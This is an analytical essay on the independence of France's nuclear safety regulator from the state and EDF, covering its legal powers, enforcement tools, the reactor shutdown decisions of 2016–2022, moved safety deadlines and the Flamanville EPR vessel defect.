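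Regulatory capture, a regulator's drift towards serving the interests of those it regulates, can start well before anyone joins the regulator. Chevet, Abadie and ASN's first chairman, André-Claude Lacoste, all came from the Corps des mines, an elite body of state engineers recruited mostly from the École polytechnique. So did Anne Lauvergeon, who ran Areva for its first ten years. Chevet had been in charge of energy and climate policy at the ministry, and Abadie came directly from running Andra, the state's radioactive waste agency, whose sites ASN regulated. People with similar careers may trust one another too easily, and few of them are likely to doubt that France needs nuclear power. But their training also helps them recognise a poor technical argument, and Chevet's background did not stop him from warning Parliament in 2015 that reactors had no guarantee of running beyond 40 years.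 Niel, ASN's director-general, told the same hearing that 29 international experts had reviewed the French system in 2014 and listed the independence of its commissioners and staff among its good practices. People leaving ASNR for a private job must give three months' notice, so that it can compare the job with their work of the previous three years. The rule treats any company in a competitive market as private, which should cover EDF. All of this evidence is circumstantial. A better test would compare the decisions of commissioners from the Corps with those of their colleagues, but the college deliberates in private.

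### What the government decides and what ASNR decides

The 2006 law left the government in charge of the general rules and the largest decisions about each plant. The regulator makes sure the plants follow the rules. ASNR's account and the officials' 2018 testimony agree on most of this division of powers, which has changed little since.

| Decision | Government | ASNR |
|---|---|---|
| General safety rules | The minister adopts them | Gives an opinion and may propose text |
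| Technical rules that fill in the detail | The minister must approve them | Writes them |
| Creating or dismantling a plant | Issues a decree | Examines the application and gives an opinion |
| Starting up a finished plant, or modifying one significantly | None | Decides |
| Limits on a plant's discharges | The minister must approve them | Sets them |
| Suspending a plant that presents a grave and imminent risk | The minister receives notice | Decides |
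| Suspending a plant that presents a serious risk | The minister may decide | Gives an opinion first, except in an emergency |

ASNR can therefore keep a reactor shut without anyone's approval, which is the most valuable part of its legal position. The minister's separate power to suspend a plant only adds to safety, because neither of the two suspension provisions allows a minister to restart a plant that the regulator has closed. Mortureux knew of no case in which a minister had used the power.

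The government has more influence over new plants than the table shows, because it decides first. Once it has issued the decree, EDF orders the components and pours the concrete, and the state may be lending most of the money. ASNR decides on start-up years later, when EDF has spent nearly the whole construction budget. ASNR still has the same legal power to refuse permission, but refusing has become far more expensive.

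Ministers can also influence every plant at once by refusing to approve a technical rule that ASNR has written, or by delaying approval. In practice, the ministry has needed the regulator's help. Mortureux said that the team preparing nuclear safety rules and approvals had eight people, who were in constant contact with ASN and IRSN. A team that small could easily have delayed a technical rule but would have found it difficult to dispute one on its merits.

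Responsibility for nuclear safety policy has also moved within the government. In 2018 it sat with the ecology ministry. A decree of 8 January 2025, also in ASNR's list, transferred it to a minister for industry and energy under the economy minister, though the specialist safety team stayed at the ecology ministry. A reshuffle in February 2026 replaced that post with a minister delegate for energy, again under the economy minister. The economy ministry also houses the agency that manages the state's shares in EDF. For at least a year, then, the minister responsible for nuclear safety policy served under the minister responsible for the state's investment in EDF. This brought the state's conflicting responsibilities for safety and ownership closer together, though nothing suggests that it changed a particular rule.

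The 2018 hearing illustrates how much a general rule can matter. Barbara Pompili, who led the inquiry, asked why ASN's decisions often contained the phrase "under economically acceptable conditions". The officials replied that money played no part when safety was at stake. They doubted that the phrase appeared in any real safety decision and suggested it came from a European directive on industrial emissions. Before the hearing ended, Pompili's staff found the phrase in a ministerial order of 7 February 2012. The order defines the safety demonstration, which is the file in which an operator justifies its plant, and the definition requires accident risks to be as low as possible under economically acceptable conditions.

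A limit like this is reasonable, since engineers can always propose more safety equipment. But ministers wrote it into the rules, and the state's own company benefits if they interpret it generously. Work on revising the 2012 order continued through 2025.

### From formal notice to stop order

Most breaches never get as far as a sanction. If an inspector finds one and the operator does not put it right, ASNR can issue a formal notice, which sets a deadline for complying. If the deadline passes, ASN's guide to its enforcement committee lists what the commissioners can do next:

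- make the operator deposit a sum that covers the cost of the work;
- have the work done at the operator's expense;
- suspend the plant until it complies;
- add a penalty of up to €15,000 for each day of delay.

A grave and imminent risk allows the regulator to skip all this and suspend the plant at once.

Fines follow a separate procedure because their purpose is to punish. European and French fair-trial law requires different people to bring an accusation and to judge it. The commissioners therefore refer a case to an enforcement committee with four regular members, two from the Conseil d'État and two from the Cour de cassation, France's two highest courts. The heads of those courts choose the members, so neither the government nor the commissioners control the outcome. ASN can instead propose a settlement of up to a third of the maximum fine, but the committee must approve it and ASN must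 publish it.

The committee can fine the operator of a nuclear installation up to €10 million, or up to €1 million for breaches of the rules on nuclear pressure equipment, such as reactor vessels and steam generators. It can act only on cases the commissioners refer to it, and they can refer a case only if the operator has disobeyed a formal notice. The committee therefore cannot fine a firm that breaks a rule for years but repairs the fault by the notice's deadline, though inspectors may still report an offence to the public prosecutor.

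These sums are small compared with the cost of a shutdown. At the illustrative price used earlier, the largest possible fine equals about nine days of sales from one reactor, and the highest daily penalty is less than 1.5% of a day's sales. Fines and daily penalties are mainly useful for faults that do not justify a shutdown.

Chevet had this kind of fault in mind when he told Parliament in 2015 that he wanted daily penalties. The deputy Alain Marty had reminded him that he regretted having no sanction except shutting an installation down. Chevet gave the example of old waste at La Hague, Areva's plant for treating used fuel. Ministers and the regulator had been asking for the waste to be treated for more than 20 years. He said a day's delay did not matter, but 20 years was unacceptable. At today's maximum rate, 20 years of daily penalties would come to about €110 million.

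The complaint was somewhat exaggerated. At the same hearing, Niel said ASN had begun a deposit procedure against CIS bio, a maker of radioactive medicines that had failed to install automatic fire protection. Chevet himself said ASN had several sanctions available for La Hague and would not hesitate to use them. ASN could already force an operator to pay for a defined piece of work, but it lacked a simple way to make delay expensive.

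Parliament agreed to stronger sanctions in August 2015, and an ordinance of February 2016 created the daily penalties and the fines. It also extended ASN's powers to suppliers and subcontractors working outside nuclear sites. But the fines could not be used without a decree on the committee, and Merle told the 2018 inquiry that ASN was still stuck with "all or nothing". The government published the decree only in March 2019, and the committee did not begin work until 19 October 2021, so no one could impose a fine until more than six years after the law. The government was responsible for about half of that delay, whatever the reason, because it had not published the decree.

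ASN seems not to have hurried to use its new powers. Its college could impose daily penalties without the sanctions committee, but according to a deputy's written question to the government in the Assemblée nationale, from before the 2019 decree, it had imposed none since the ordinance. It is unclear whether the sanctions committee has fined an operator since 2021. Armand (2024), in *Amendement n° CE97*, persuaded a parliamentary committee to drop a clause of the 2024 bill about reporting on the sanctions committee's work, because ASN's annual report already covered it. A lack of fines would not prove weakness, since operators may comply as soon as they receive a formal notice, which rules out a fine. Without fines, though, ASN's reputation would rest mainly on shutdowns, as it did in 2015.

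### Publicity

In 2018 Merle also described ASN's website, where the law obliges it to say what it thinks, as a weapon. The college publishes its decisions and formal opinions, signed by the commissioners present at the meeting. Under the 2024 law, ASNR must also publish the results of its expert assessments and the advice of its standing groups of experts. It presents an annual report to Parliament and supports the local information committees around nuclear sites. A minister who wanted a reactor to restart against this advice would have to dispute published findings that journalists, EDF's critics and foreign regulators could read.

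Public access to expert results is less secure than it looks, because ASNR controls when they are published. It normally publishes them with the decision they concern, but it can choose otherwise. Previously, IRSN's opinions could be published before ASN decided, so outsiders could contribute to the debate beforehand. The college meets in private, and ASNR staff must avoid taking public positions that could harm the authority's work. An expert who disagrees with a decision therefore has few ways to say so openly, apart from whistleblowing under legal protection.

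In June 2026 ASNR and the two main bodies for public information on nuclear safety marked 20 years of the transparency law. In a joint statement published by the national association of local information committees (ANCCLI, 2026), they called transparency part of safety itself and warned that it "is never acquired". They run the system they were praising, so their warning is more informative than their praise.

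### How much independence state ownership requires

The lawyer Hubert Delzangles (2013), in *L'indépendance de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire, des progrès à envisager*, distinguishes organic independence, which concerns the regulator's structure, from functional independence, which concerns how it works. A regulator can have each kind to a greater or lesser degree, from the government as well as from the operators. Delzangles argues that because the government owns a large part of the main nuclear firms, independence has to be maximal, or a conflict of interest could endanger safety. ASN's status as an independent authority therefore doesn't establish that it is independent enough.

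The state has since bought out EDF's other shareholders, so on his reasoning the case has become stronger. Edwards and Waverman's results for telephone companies also support his argument.

"Maximal" is nevertheless a difficult standard to apply, because somebody has to appoint the commissioners and set their budget. If the college chose its own successors, set its own tax and wrote its own rules, it would be free from ministerial pressure, but voters would have no way to correct its mistakes. Some protections against the government also increase the regulator's dependence on the firm, as a tax paid mostly by EDF might. Ministers would worry about electricity supply in a cold winter even if EDF were private, so the regulator would need considerable protection whoever owned the firm.

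His argument works better as a guide to priorities. The state's conflict of interest is worst where a decision costs it most, so the regulator's independence most needs protection in decisions on shutdowns and the start-up of new plants. French law protects these decisions well, because the college makes both alone. It is weaker on funding, the general rules and the appointment of a majority of the college, where the state, which owns EDF, has the final say. The President's power to appoint that majority would be the easiest of these to change, and the 2024 amendment shows that a modest version of this change was available.

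Delzangles also asks whether formal cooperation between national regulators would help ASN or carry risks. Foreign regulators have no stake in EDF's dividend, and a common European position is harder for one government to overturn. In 2014 Europe's regulators agreed on a common position for managing nuclear accidents, which Chevet said was against all expectations. But regulators who review one another have reasons to soften their criticism, and a common standard may be only as strict as the least demanding country will accept.

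### Military sites

None of these protections applies to the nuclear installations that the state uses for defence. The 2006 law (*Loi n° 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006*, ASNR's consolidated version, 2008) exempts them from the ordinary permit system. A separate decree sets their obligations and has to reconcile nuclear safety principles with defence needs. Equipment inside a defence installation's boundary counts as part of it if the installation needs it to operate, so even an ordinary-looking building there can fall outside ASNR's reach.

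The delegate for nuclear safety and radiation protection for defence installations and activities oversees these sites and serves the ministers responsible for defence and industry. There is no college with members chosen by Parliament, and the post lacks the legal status that protects ASNR from instructions. A delegate may be competent and strict, but the arrangement is formally close to self-regulation by government, since the state runs the activity, writes its rules and employs the person who checks compliance.

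Until the end of 2024, the delegate's technical experts at least worked outside the defence ministry, in a department of IRSN, whose main business was civil. When Parliament abolished IRSN, most of its staff moved to ASNR, but these experts did not. The decree of 3 January 2025 changed some of the delegate's duties and placed the experts' department, the Direction de l'expertise nucléaire de défense et de sécurité, under the defence minister, whose navy runs the submarine reactors they assess for safety.

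There are practical reasons for this. The designs are secret, few people understand them, and a civil authority that publishes its expert findings would be poorly suited to handling them. The decree also provides for the department to give ASNR information and technical support, which keeps some contact between military and civil experts, but it does not give ASNR any power to stop a military reactor.

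## Decisions in which ASN made EDF stop or repair reactors

ASN could close a civil reactor without a minister's consent. Its independence in practice depended on how far it was willing to use that power against the state's interests, and most of the evidence on this comes from four episodes between 2016 and 2022.

A decision is good evidence of ASN's independence if it cost the state money as EDF's owner, the law allowed ASN to choose a cheaper option, and the decision stayed in force until EDF had done what ASN asked. When EDF shuts down a reactor before ASN has asked it to, the shutdown is evidence of EDF's caution and only weak evidence of ASN's independence.

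The condition about a cheaper option matters most, because any regulator would stop a reactor with a burst pipe, whoever owned it. A decision shows that ASN was willing to impose a loss only if a competent engineer could have defended something cheaper. A decision can therefore pass the test and still be a mistake, because ASN may have been wrong to reject the cheaper course.

### Carbon in the steam generators, 2016–2017

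When the steel ingot for a very large forging cools, carbon collects in parts of it. If the forge does not cut those parts away, the finished piece has patches that are less tough than they should be and could break suddenly. Areva found such patches in the vessel of the new reactor at Flamanville, and ASN asked EDF to look for them in its operating reactors.

The search led to the bowls at the base of the steam generators. According to EDF's *Ségrégation carbone fonds des générateurs de vapeur du parc nucléaire en exploitation* (2017), EDF and Areva told ASN in September 2015 that 26 bowls made by the Japanese forge JCFC and installed in 12 reactors might have the flaw. Bowls from Areva's forge at Le Creusot brought the total to 18 reactors, the number given in ASN's *Certain EDF reactor steam generators in service could contain an anomaly* (2016).

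At first ASN did not make EDF stop reactors early for inspection. On 22 April 2016 it asked EDF to justify keeping the steam generators in service, according to a timeline prepared for a meeting with local information committees (ASN, 2017). EDF was to measure the carbon and look for cracks at each reactor's next planned shutdown.

On 18 October 2016, ASN gave EDF three months to inspect the steam generators of five reactors (*Additional inspections required on steam generators of five EDF reactors*). EDF had to shut the reactors down to inspect them. It could not wait for the next planned refuelling, according to *EDF Confirms Shutdown Dates Of Five More Reactors For Steam Generator Checks* (Dalton, 2016). Eleven days before the order, EDF (2016) had sent ASN a technical report arguing that all the steam generators were fully safe to operate.

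ASN's October order forced five reactors to stop early, and ASN controlled when seven others could run again. French officials usually say that ASN stopped all twelve that winter, which is a slight overstatement. All twelve had the bowls that might contain the most carbon, but Enerdata's *EDF delays nuclear plant restart, 18 reactors in safety probe (France)* (2016) lists the seven as already inspected. EDF had to postpone the restart of two of those, Gravelines 2 and Dampierre 3, until mid-November.

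Under EDF's October schedule, the five reactors would be idle for a combined 152 days. At the average output and illustrative price used earlier, that is about 2.7 TWh of lost output and €160 million in lost sales. Most of the loss fell on the state, which held well over four-fifths of the shares. The estimate excludes the delayed restarts and the higher price of electricity in winter.

The threat to the electricity supply probably worried ministers more than the money did. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Pierre-Franck Chevet, président de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2018), ASN's chairman told deputies that the grid was under very heavy strain until February 2017. He said it came through fairly well, but that the outcome had depended on a degree or two of temperature.

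According to ASN's *Carbon concentration anomaly in the steel*, on 11 January 2017 EDF asked for two more weeks to inspect the second reactor at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, because of the risk to the grid. By then ASN had examined the results for nine of the twelve reactors and let them restart.

The government told Parliament about ASN's demand in a written answer to a deputy, published by the Assemblée nationale. The government described the audits at Areva and the analyses by EDF as a way to guarantee the safety and performance of the fleet and the quality of the equipment that France sells. A state that exports reactor parts has a commercial reason to want credible inspections, even expensive ones.

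The five early shutdowns pass the test because ASN had been following a cheaper lawful course for six months and gave it up as winter approached. The technical disagreement was narrow, however. On the day of the order, ASN's expert institute advised that the reactors already stopped could restart if the measurements did not contradict EDF's analysis (IRSN, 2016). The institute was thus prepared to accept EDF's reasoning, and ASN was insisting that EDF check it.

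### The canal embankment at Tricastin, 2017

The four Tricastin reactors stand beside a canal whose water is higher than the site. In August 2017 EDF reported that part of the canal's embankment might collapse in the strongest earthquake that the plant's safety case had to cover. The resulting flood could have led to a meltdown in all four reactors and kept emergency crews from reaching them, much as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011.

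EDF wanted to strengthen the embankment while the reactors ran. ASN disagreed, and in late September it ordered EDF to shut all four until the work was done. ASN allowed them to restart in early December. At the illustrative price, shutting four reactors for roughly 68 days would cost EDF about €290 million in sales. This is probably an upper limit, since the Tricastin reactors are among the smaller ones in the fleet and EDF would have stopped them at times for maintenance anyway.

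This is a clearer example of a stop order than the one for the steam generators, because EDF could have done the work with the reactors running. ASN closed them only to remove the risk during the repair. That risk was small. Suppose an earthquake of the necessary strength happens once in 10,000 years (an invented figure). The chance of one during ten weeks of repairs is then about 1 in 50,000. If it caused the €400 billion accident imagined earlier, the shutdown saved €8 million in expected damage, far less than it cost.

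On those numbers ASN was too strict, though a flood that wrecked four reactors might do far more damage than the example assumes. But ASN did not reason this way. Bernard Doroszczuk, who succeeded Chevet as chairman in November 2018, told a later inquiry that American regulators accept some very unlikely situations that ASN does not, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de MM. Bernard Doroszczuk* (2023). Earthquake probabilities are also not well known. In November 2019 an earthquake struck Le Teil, about 25 kilometres from Tricastin, and Doroszczuk cited it as a reason to study another nearby plant, Cruas, more closely.

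The Tricastin order clearly passes the test. It cost the state money, EDF had proposed a cheaper alternative, and the reactors stayed shut until EDF had reinforced the embankment. An owner weighing expected losses might have refused to bear that cost.

### The welds at Flamanville, 2019

The new reactor at Flamanville, which uses the EPR design, has thick pipes that carry steam from the steam generators through the wall of the reactor building to the turbine. EDF designed the plant on the assumption that these pipes could not break, so they had to be made to the highest standards. As Chevet explained in 2018, this assumption lets a designer leave out the restraints that would stop a broken pipe from thrashing about, which gives inspectors easier access to the pipe. But if the welds are poor, the plant lacks both the restraints and the quality that was meant to make them unnecessary.

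The contractors had not met the standard because nobody had passed it on to them. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition M. Pierre-Franck Chevet, président de l'autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2018), the companies building the reactor noticed the problem in 2015, but ASN heard of it only at the end of 2016. ASN inspected in February 2017 and found the problem more serious than the first reports suggested. A year later EDF still maintained that the welds would not affect safety, cost or the timetable. Chevet told deputies that he was very far from being able to confirm this, and that the reactor could not start without his authorisation.

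Eight of the welds were inside the wall of the reactor building and especially hard to reach. EDF hoped to show by tests and calculation that they were sound enough, and later asked whether it could start the reactor first and repair them afterwards. In June 2019 ASN replied that EDF must repair them before start-up. EDF then raised its construction cost estimate by €1.5 billion, to €12.4 billion in 2015 prices, and postponed fuel loading to the end of 2022. After further delays, the reactor started in 2024.

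The state owned almost 84% of EDF's shares in 2019, so it bore about €1.25 billion of the extra cost. ASN could lawfully have accepted EDF's calculations, because French rules allow a firm to use more elaborate proof to justify a part that misses its specification. ASN had accepted such a proof for the bottom of the same reactor's vessel. The repair order was the most expensive of ASN's three orders, and EDF did the repairs.

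Politicians and auditors mostly blamed the industry. Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, whose department managed the state's shares, publicly criticised how the nuclear industry had run the project. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), a report to EDF's chief executive, Jean-Bernard Lévy, has a whole chapter on the project's setbacks. Doroszczuk later drew on it to argue that EDF had begun building before finishing the detailed design. Lévy responded with a plan to improve the quality of nuclear work, which he presented to the Assemblée nationale.

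Part of the cost came from delay in dealing with the welds. Doroszczuk told the deputies that the builders of a sister reactor in Finland had found similar faults at about the same stage of construction. They replaced the welds at once, which took nine months. At Flamanville, construction continued around the bad welds while EDF tried to justify them. EDF was responsible for the late warning in 2016, but ASN then let EDF argue for more than two years that the welds could stay. If ASN had refused earlier, the state would have spent less and the reactor would have been just as safe.

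### Stress corrosion, 2021–2022

Stress corrosion causes cracks in metal that is under tension and in contact with hot water. Late in 2021, during a ten-year review, EDF found such cracks in pipes leading to the main cooling circuit, including pipes that would inject water into the reactor after a leak. Nobody had expected them in that place or that type of steel.

EDF acted first, shutting down reactors to cut out and examine pieces of pipe because no other inspection method then worked well enough. About a dozen reactors were out of service for this reason in the first half of 2022. In July EDF proposed to concentrate on the 16 of its 56 reactors most likely to have cracks, and ASN accepted the plan. By January 2023 EDF had repaired seven of the 16, was checking or repairing three, and expected to deal with the other six during planned shutdowns that year.

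EDF lost nearly 80 TWh of nuclear output in 2022, about as much as 12 average reactors produce in a year, though cracks were not the only cause. At €60 per megawatt-hour, that output would have been worth €4.8 billion. EDF's financial loss was much larger because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed European electricity prices to record levels and EDF had to buy back power it had already sold. In September 2022, EDF estimated the effect on that year's earnings at about €29 billion.

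Ministers wanted the reactors running again. Agnès Pannier-Runacher, the energy minister, announced in early September that EDF had promised to restart all of them by the winter, but EDF missed that target. When a deputy asked Doroszczuk whether ASN's authorisations had caused the delays, he replied that ASN had never held EDF up and that the company had been short of qualified welders and materials.

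Although this episode was costly, it is poor evidence of ASN's independence. EDF decided to stop the reactors, and ASN's main decision was to approve a plan that let most of the fleet keep running. EDF may have acted quickly because it expected ASN to order the shutdowns otherwise, especially after Tricastin. A good regulator should have that effect, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from ordinary caution at EDF.

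| Case | Reactors | Who moved first | Cheaper lawful option | Approximate loss | Did ASN's decision hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generators, 2016–2017 | 12, with 5 under the October order | ASN, for those 5 | Inspect at the next planned refuelling | €160 million in sales for those 5 | Yes, though EDF sought two more weeks for one reactor |
| Tricastin embankment, 2017 | 4 | ASN | Repair with the reactors running | Up to €290 million in sales | Yes |
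| Flamanville welds, 2019 | 1, under construction | ASN | Accept EDF's calculations, or repair after start-up | €1.5 billion in added cost | Yes |
| Stress corrosion, 2021–2022 | About 12 at first, then 16 priority reactors | EDF | Wait for planned stops | Much of an 80 TWh loss | ASN approved EDF's own plan |

### Deadlines that ASN moved

ASN was much more flexible about improvements than about defects. After Fukushima, it required EDF to give every reactor a "hardened core", a set of equipment that could cool the fuel and limit a severe accident even in extreme conditions. An important part was an extra diesel generator for each reactor, in a building strong enough to survive when all other power had failed. In 2012, ASN set a deadline of 31 December 2018.

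EDF missed the deadline at almost all its reactors. On 26 February 2019, eight weeks late, ASN extended it to the end of 2020 for 54 of EDF's 58 reactors, Nuclear Engineering International reported. ASN wrote in its annual report that it considered EDF's difficulties justified, because the works were large and complex and some sites had particular problems. In exchange, it required EDF to make the existing power sources more robust. EDF finished the last diesel generator in February 2021.

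The state had some part in this as owner. The government told Parliament that it did not intervene directly in EDF's purchasing. But according to its answer, published by the Assemblée nationale, the diesel contract had to go first to a contracts committee on which the state had a seat, and then to EDF's board, where the state's directors could put its view. Nothing in the answer suggests that the state slowed the work, but it was in a position to know early how the project was going.

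WISE-Paris, a consultancy critical of the nuclear industry, objected most strongly to ASN's treatment of Fessenheim, the oldest plant. EDF had never started building diesel generators there because it expected the plant to close before the deadline. The closure slipped, and in October 2018 EDF asked to run both reactors without them. ASN proposed to drop the requirement if EDF improved the existing power sources. WISE-Paris' *Consultation du public sur le projet de décision n° 2018-DC-0XXX* (2018) pointed out that the new generators were meant for when the existing sources had all failed, so improving those sources was no substitute. The fuel ponds would also need protection for years after the reactors closed. The consultancy complained that ASN changed its rules so that EDF would not be in breach, whether EDF had struggled to do the work or chosen not to.

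That last complaint is the most damaging because it is largely true of the diesels, which Fessenheim ran without until it closed in 2020. The exemption is easier to defend in hindsight than it was when ASN proposed it, because EDF had not yet legally committed to a closing date.

The rest of the hardened core is taking much longer. *Les mesures de renforcement du parc nucléaire français, dix ans après Fukushima* (Besnard and Marignac, 2021) compared ASN's requirements with what EDF had built. ASN had expected applying the lessons of Fukushima to take about ten years. The first group of measures, including a mobile emergency team, was ready on time in 2015, apart from a system to shut reactors down automatically in an earthquake. But the most demanding equipment, such as the means to contain a melted core, will not be in every reactor until 2036 at the earliest, and possibly 2039, about 25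 years after ASN called these measures necessary.

Besnard and Marignac wrote for Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power, but worked mostly from ASN documents. They also found it hard to establish what EDF had completed. ASN had stopped tracking the programme separately and made it part of the ten-year reviews. When Greenpeace asked about 25 measures, ASN took eleven weeks to reply. EDF had filled in the reply's table of dates, which covered only the measures it had finished.

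The ten-year reviews are also slow. WISE-Paris' *Enjeux du 4ème réexamen périodique de sûreté des réacteurs 900 MWe* (2019) examined how late the fourth round falls for EDF's 32 oldest reactors, whose designers had assumed 40 years of operation. In 2016, EDF's board voted to spread the cost of almost all of them over 50 years in its accounts, before ASN had decided whether they could run that long. Chevet said in 2018 that he did not feel pressured by this. ASN issued its general conditions in February 2021. EDF makes the most important changes during each reactor's review and has about five more years for the others. The last work is therefore due in 2034, when even the youngest of the 32 will be more than 45 years old.

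Doroszczuk defended the spacing as what the industry could manage. EDF needed six times as much mechanical work, such as welding and piping, between 2020 and 2026 as before. Impossible deadlines would lead to late or bad work, and ASN had already seen bad work at Flamanville. Chevet had argued that if ASN demands something expensive that adds little safety, less money remains for changes that would add more. He also said he had never known ASN to hold back a demand it thought absolutely necessary.

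These are good reasons for a long programme, but they do not explain why the delay cost EDF so little. ASN could hardly have shut 54 reactors over missing diesels, but it could have imposed daily penalties instead of moving the deadline. If the law allowed ASN to penalise each reactor separately, the maximum of €15,000 a day per reactor would have cost EDF almost €600 million over the two extra years.

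### What plants report, and what they leave out

In all four episodes, ASN depended on EDF or Areva to tell it about the defect. At Flamanville, more than a year passed before anyone told it. Even a determined regulator is therefore limited by how honestly companies report faults.

Plant managers must report every "significant safety event", usually a minor departure from the operating rules. IRSN's *La sûreté et la radioprotection du parc électronucléaire en France en 2016* counted 582 events that year, 4% fewer than in 2015. The fall could mean either that the plants had become safer or that managers had become less willing to report.

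*Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) separates the two by testing whether plants behaved differently when their local information committee had more money. It uses 234 yearly records of individual reactors from 2008 to 2015. Every French nuclear plant has such a committee, made up of local politicians, environmental groups, unions and experts, which questions the plant's managers and informs the public but cannot punish anyone. The committees' yearly budgets range from about €5,000 to more than €190,000, partly because some départements, the local authorities that fund them together with ASN, give more than others.

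A département might give its committee more money when a plant was causing concern, so a simple comparison could mislead. The economists therefore looked at errors in the départements' budget forecasts. A département that collected more revenue than it expected tended to give its committee more two years later, for reasons that presumably had nothing to do with the reactor.

They then compared events that a manager can fail to report, such as a breach of procedure, with automatic shutdowns, which a manager cannot hide because the plant stops producing electricity. If better-funded committees made plants safer, automatic shutdowns should have become rarer. If the committees only made managers more open, reports of other events should have risen while shutdowns stayed about the same.

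The results are consistent with greater openness. An extra €2,000 a year for a committee raised compliance with the reporting rules by about 1%, but the economists found no significant improvement in safety. A later version, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, 2020), used records going back to 1978 and reached the same conclusion. The *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* published the work in 2022.

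The finding is less solid than its publication history suggests. In the 2017 version, when the economists compared each reactor only with its own record in other years, the result passed only the weakest of the usual tests of statistical significance. An early conference summary by Bizet, *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, had reported the opposite pattern, with fewer incident reports when budgets were larger. The draft that Chabé-Ferret (2017) discussed that June, in *Comment on “Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring”*, also used a different method, relying on the number of Green party candidates instead of budget errors. Economists often revise their methods in response to criticism, but the change in the result's sign is a reason for some caution.

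The study also measures the effect of local committees, not of ASN. It is relevant here because managers seem to have some discretion over what they report, and public attention affects how they use it. ASN's inspectors can read a plant's internal records, but they cannot read all of them.

Automatic shutdowns are a better guide to safety because nobody can conceal them. EDF counted 15 across the fleet in 2022 and says the yearly average has fallen by a factor of four over twenty years. The 2022 figure means little because so many reactors were already idle. The long decline is stronger evidence, but it can't be credited to ASN alone, since an operator also has a commercial reason to avoid sudden stops.

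### Why the reactors stopped

The stops may have happened because ASN was independent, because EDF feared an accident as much as ASN did, or because France had enough reactors to do without a few.

Fear of an accident explains the stress-corrosion shutdowns well. A serious accident would probably end EDF's nuclear business, so the company had a strong reason to find out how deep the cracks were. That fear does not explain the other three cases, in which EDF told ASN that the steam generators were safe, that Tricastin could run during the repairs and that the welds could stay. EDF's managers may have feared an accident but sincerely believed that none was likely. In that case, someone with less to lose from a shutdown had to overrule them. EDF could also have challenged ASN in court. CIS bio, which makes radioactive medicines, did so over fire protection, and ASN won before the Conseil d'État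 only after a long dispute.

Spare capacity explains more of the pattern, because ASN was stricter when France could manage without the reactors. The Tricastin order shut 7% of EDF's reactors in autumn and ended before the coldest months. The steam-generator problem affected 21%. The diesel deadline, on which ASN gave way, applied to 93%. Flamanville's new reactor had never supplied electricity, so keeping it shut could not cause a blackout.

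That comparison is also weaker because the problems were of different kinds. The weak embankment meant that Tricastin did not meet its existing standard, whereas the diesels would have raised the standard. Even a regulator that gave no thought to the electricity supply might well have treated the embankment as urgent and allowed years for the diesels.

Spare capacity does not fully explain the weld decision, either. It explains why ministers could tolerate the delay, but not why ASN imposed it when EDF had offered to repair the welds later. Together with Tricastin, the decision is the best evidence that ASN could go against EDF's advice even when doing so lost the state a great deal of money.

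There is less evidence on whether ASN would risk a blackout. Winter 2016–2017 is the only period in which it ordered early shutdowns while supply was already tight, and the weather was mild enough that it never had to make that choice. In 2013 ASN had formally asked the government to keep enough reserve in the electricity system to cover the loss of about ten reactors, so that nobody would have to choose between safety and supply. Ten years later Doroszczuk told the deputies that the warning had evidently gone unheeded.

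## The Flamanville reactor vessel and the rescue of Areva

ASN's hardest decision came in 2017, when it had to decide whether the vessel of the new EPR at Flamanville, which had not yet supplied electricity, was fit for use. The state was trying to rescue Areva, the vessel's manufacturer, but could not pay the rescue money until ASN reached a favourable conclusion, unless EDF agreed to go ahead without one. ASN accepted the vessel, with conditions. This decision is harder to interpret than a shutdown, because a regulator would have accepted the vessel if it had found the steel good enough or if it had given in to pressure.

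### Too much carbon in two domes

A domed bottom and a removable domed head close the ends of the vessel, and both have the same flaw as the steam-generator bowls. According to ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel anomaly* (2017), Areva's forge at Le Creusot left some carbon-rich steel at the centre of each dome.

Because this steel is less tough, the main danger is fast fracture, in which a small crack runs right through the metal under a sudden load.

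Such steel is commonly checked with an impact test, in which a swinging hammer breaks a small notched bar at 0 °C. Under French rules, the bar should absorb at least 60 joules. Tests in 2013 measured about 45 joules, according to *Commentaire sur le projet de décision de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (Laponche, 2018). Bernard Laponche wrote for Global Chance, a group critical of French nuclear policy, and took the figure from a report by the national committee on nuclear transparency.

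### Seven years without the right tests

Rules introduced in 2005 required manufacturers to test ordinary areas of a forging as well as its most heavily stressed parts and the places where they would weld it. ASN's *Background to the discovery of the anomaly affecting the Flamanville EPR reactor* describes what followed. In July 2007 ASN reminded Areva that Flamanville needed these additional tests. Areva sent files in 2008 and 2010, but the few test results in them could not demonstrate the quality of the steel. ASN repeated its demand in March 2011, Areva proposed a test programme in 2012, and ASN received the first results at the end of 2014.

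Areva had reason to worry as early as 2007, when it took samples from the forged discs that became the two domes. Two samples from the future head contained 0.265% and 0.277% carbon, which the transparency committee thought high enough to have raised questions at the time. The test record described the results as compliant. According to the committee, Areva told neither ASN nor EDF about the poor results of the 2013 impact tests.

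The vessel reached the site in October 2013 and EDF installed it in January 2014, almost a year before ASN saw the first test results. ASN made the defect public on 7 April 2015. The announcement came at a bad time for Areva, which was already in financial trouble, and for its owner, the French state.

On 14 December 2015 Chevet, ASN's chairman, wrote to the head of Areva. He said the company had misjudged a known metallurgical risk and had not used the best available technique, and that the domes did not meet the requirement for technical qualification (proof that the manufacturing process produces sound steel throughout the part). He also noted that Areva planned to keep working on the vessel head without waiting for further tests. The vessel head arrived at Flamanville two months later.

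ASN deserves some of the blame for this. It made its second demand nearly four years after its reminder, and in its own account it mentions no attempt to hold up manufacture or installation until Areva had done the tests. As with the welds on the same reactor, acting firmly early on would have cost much less.

### The exemption of December 2015

The shortfall in the impact test did not by itself disqualify the vessel, because the rules let a manufacturer prove by other means that its steel is tough enough. But Areva had also failed to qualify its manufacturing process, and later testing could not correct that. The vessel therefore needed an exemption, which ASN eventually granted under Article 9 of a ministerial order of 30 December 2015.

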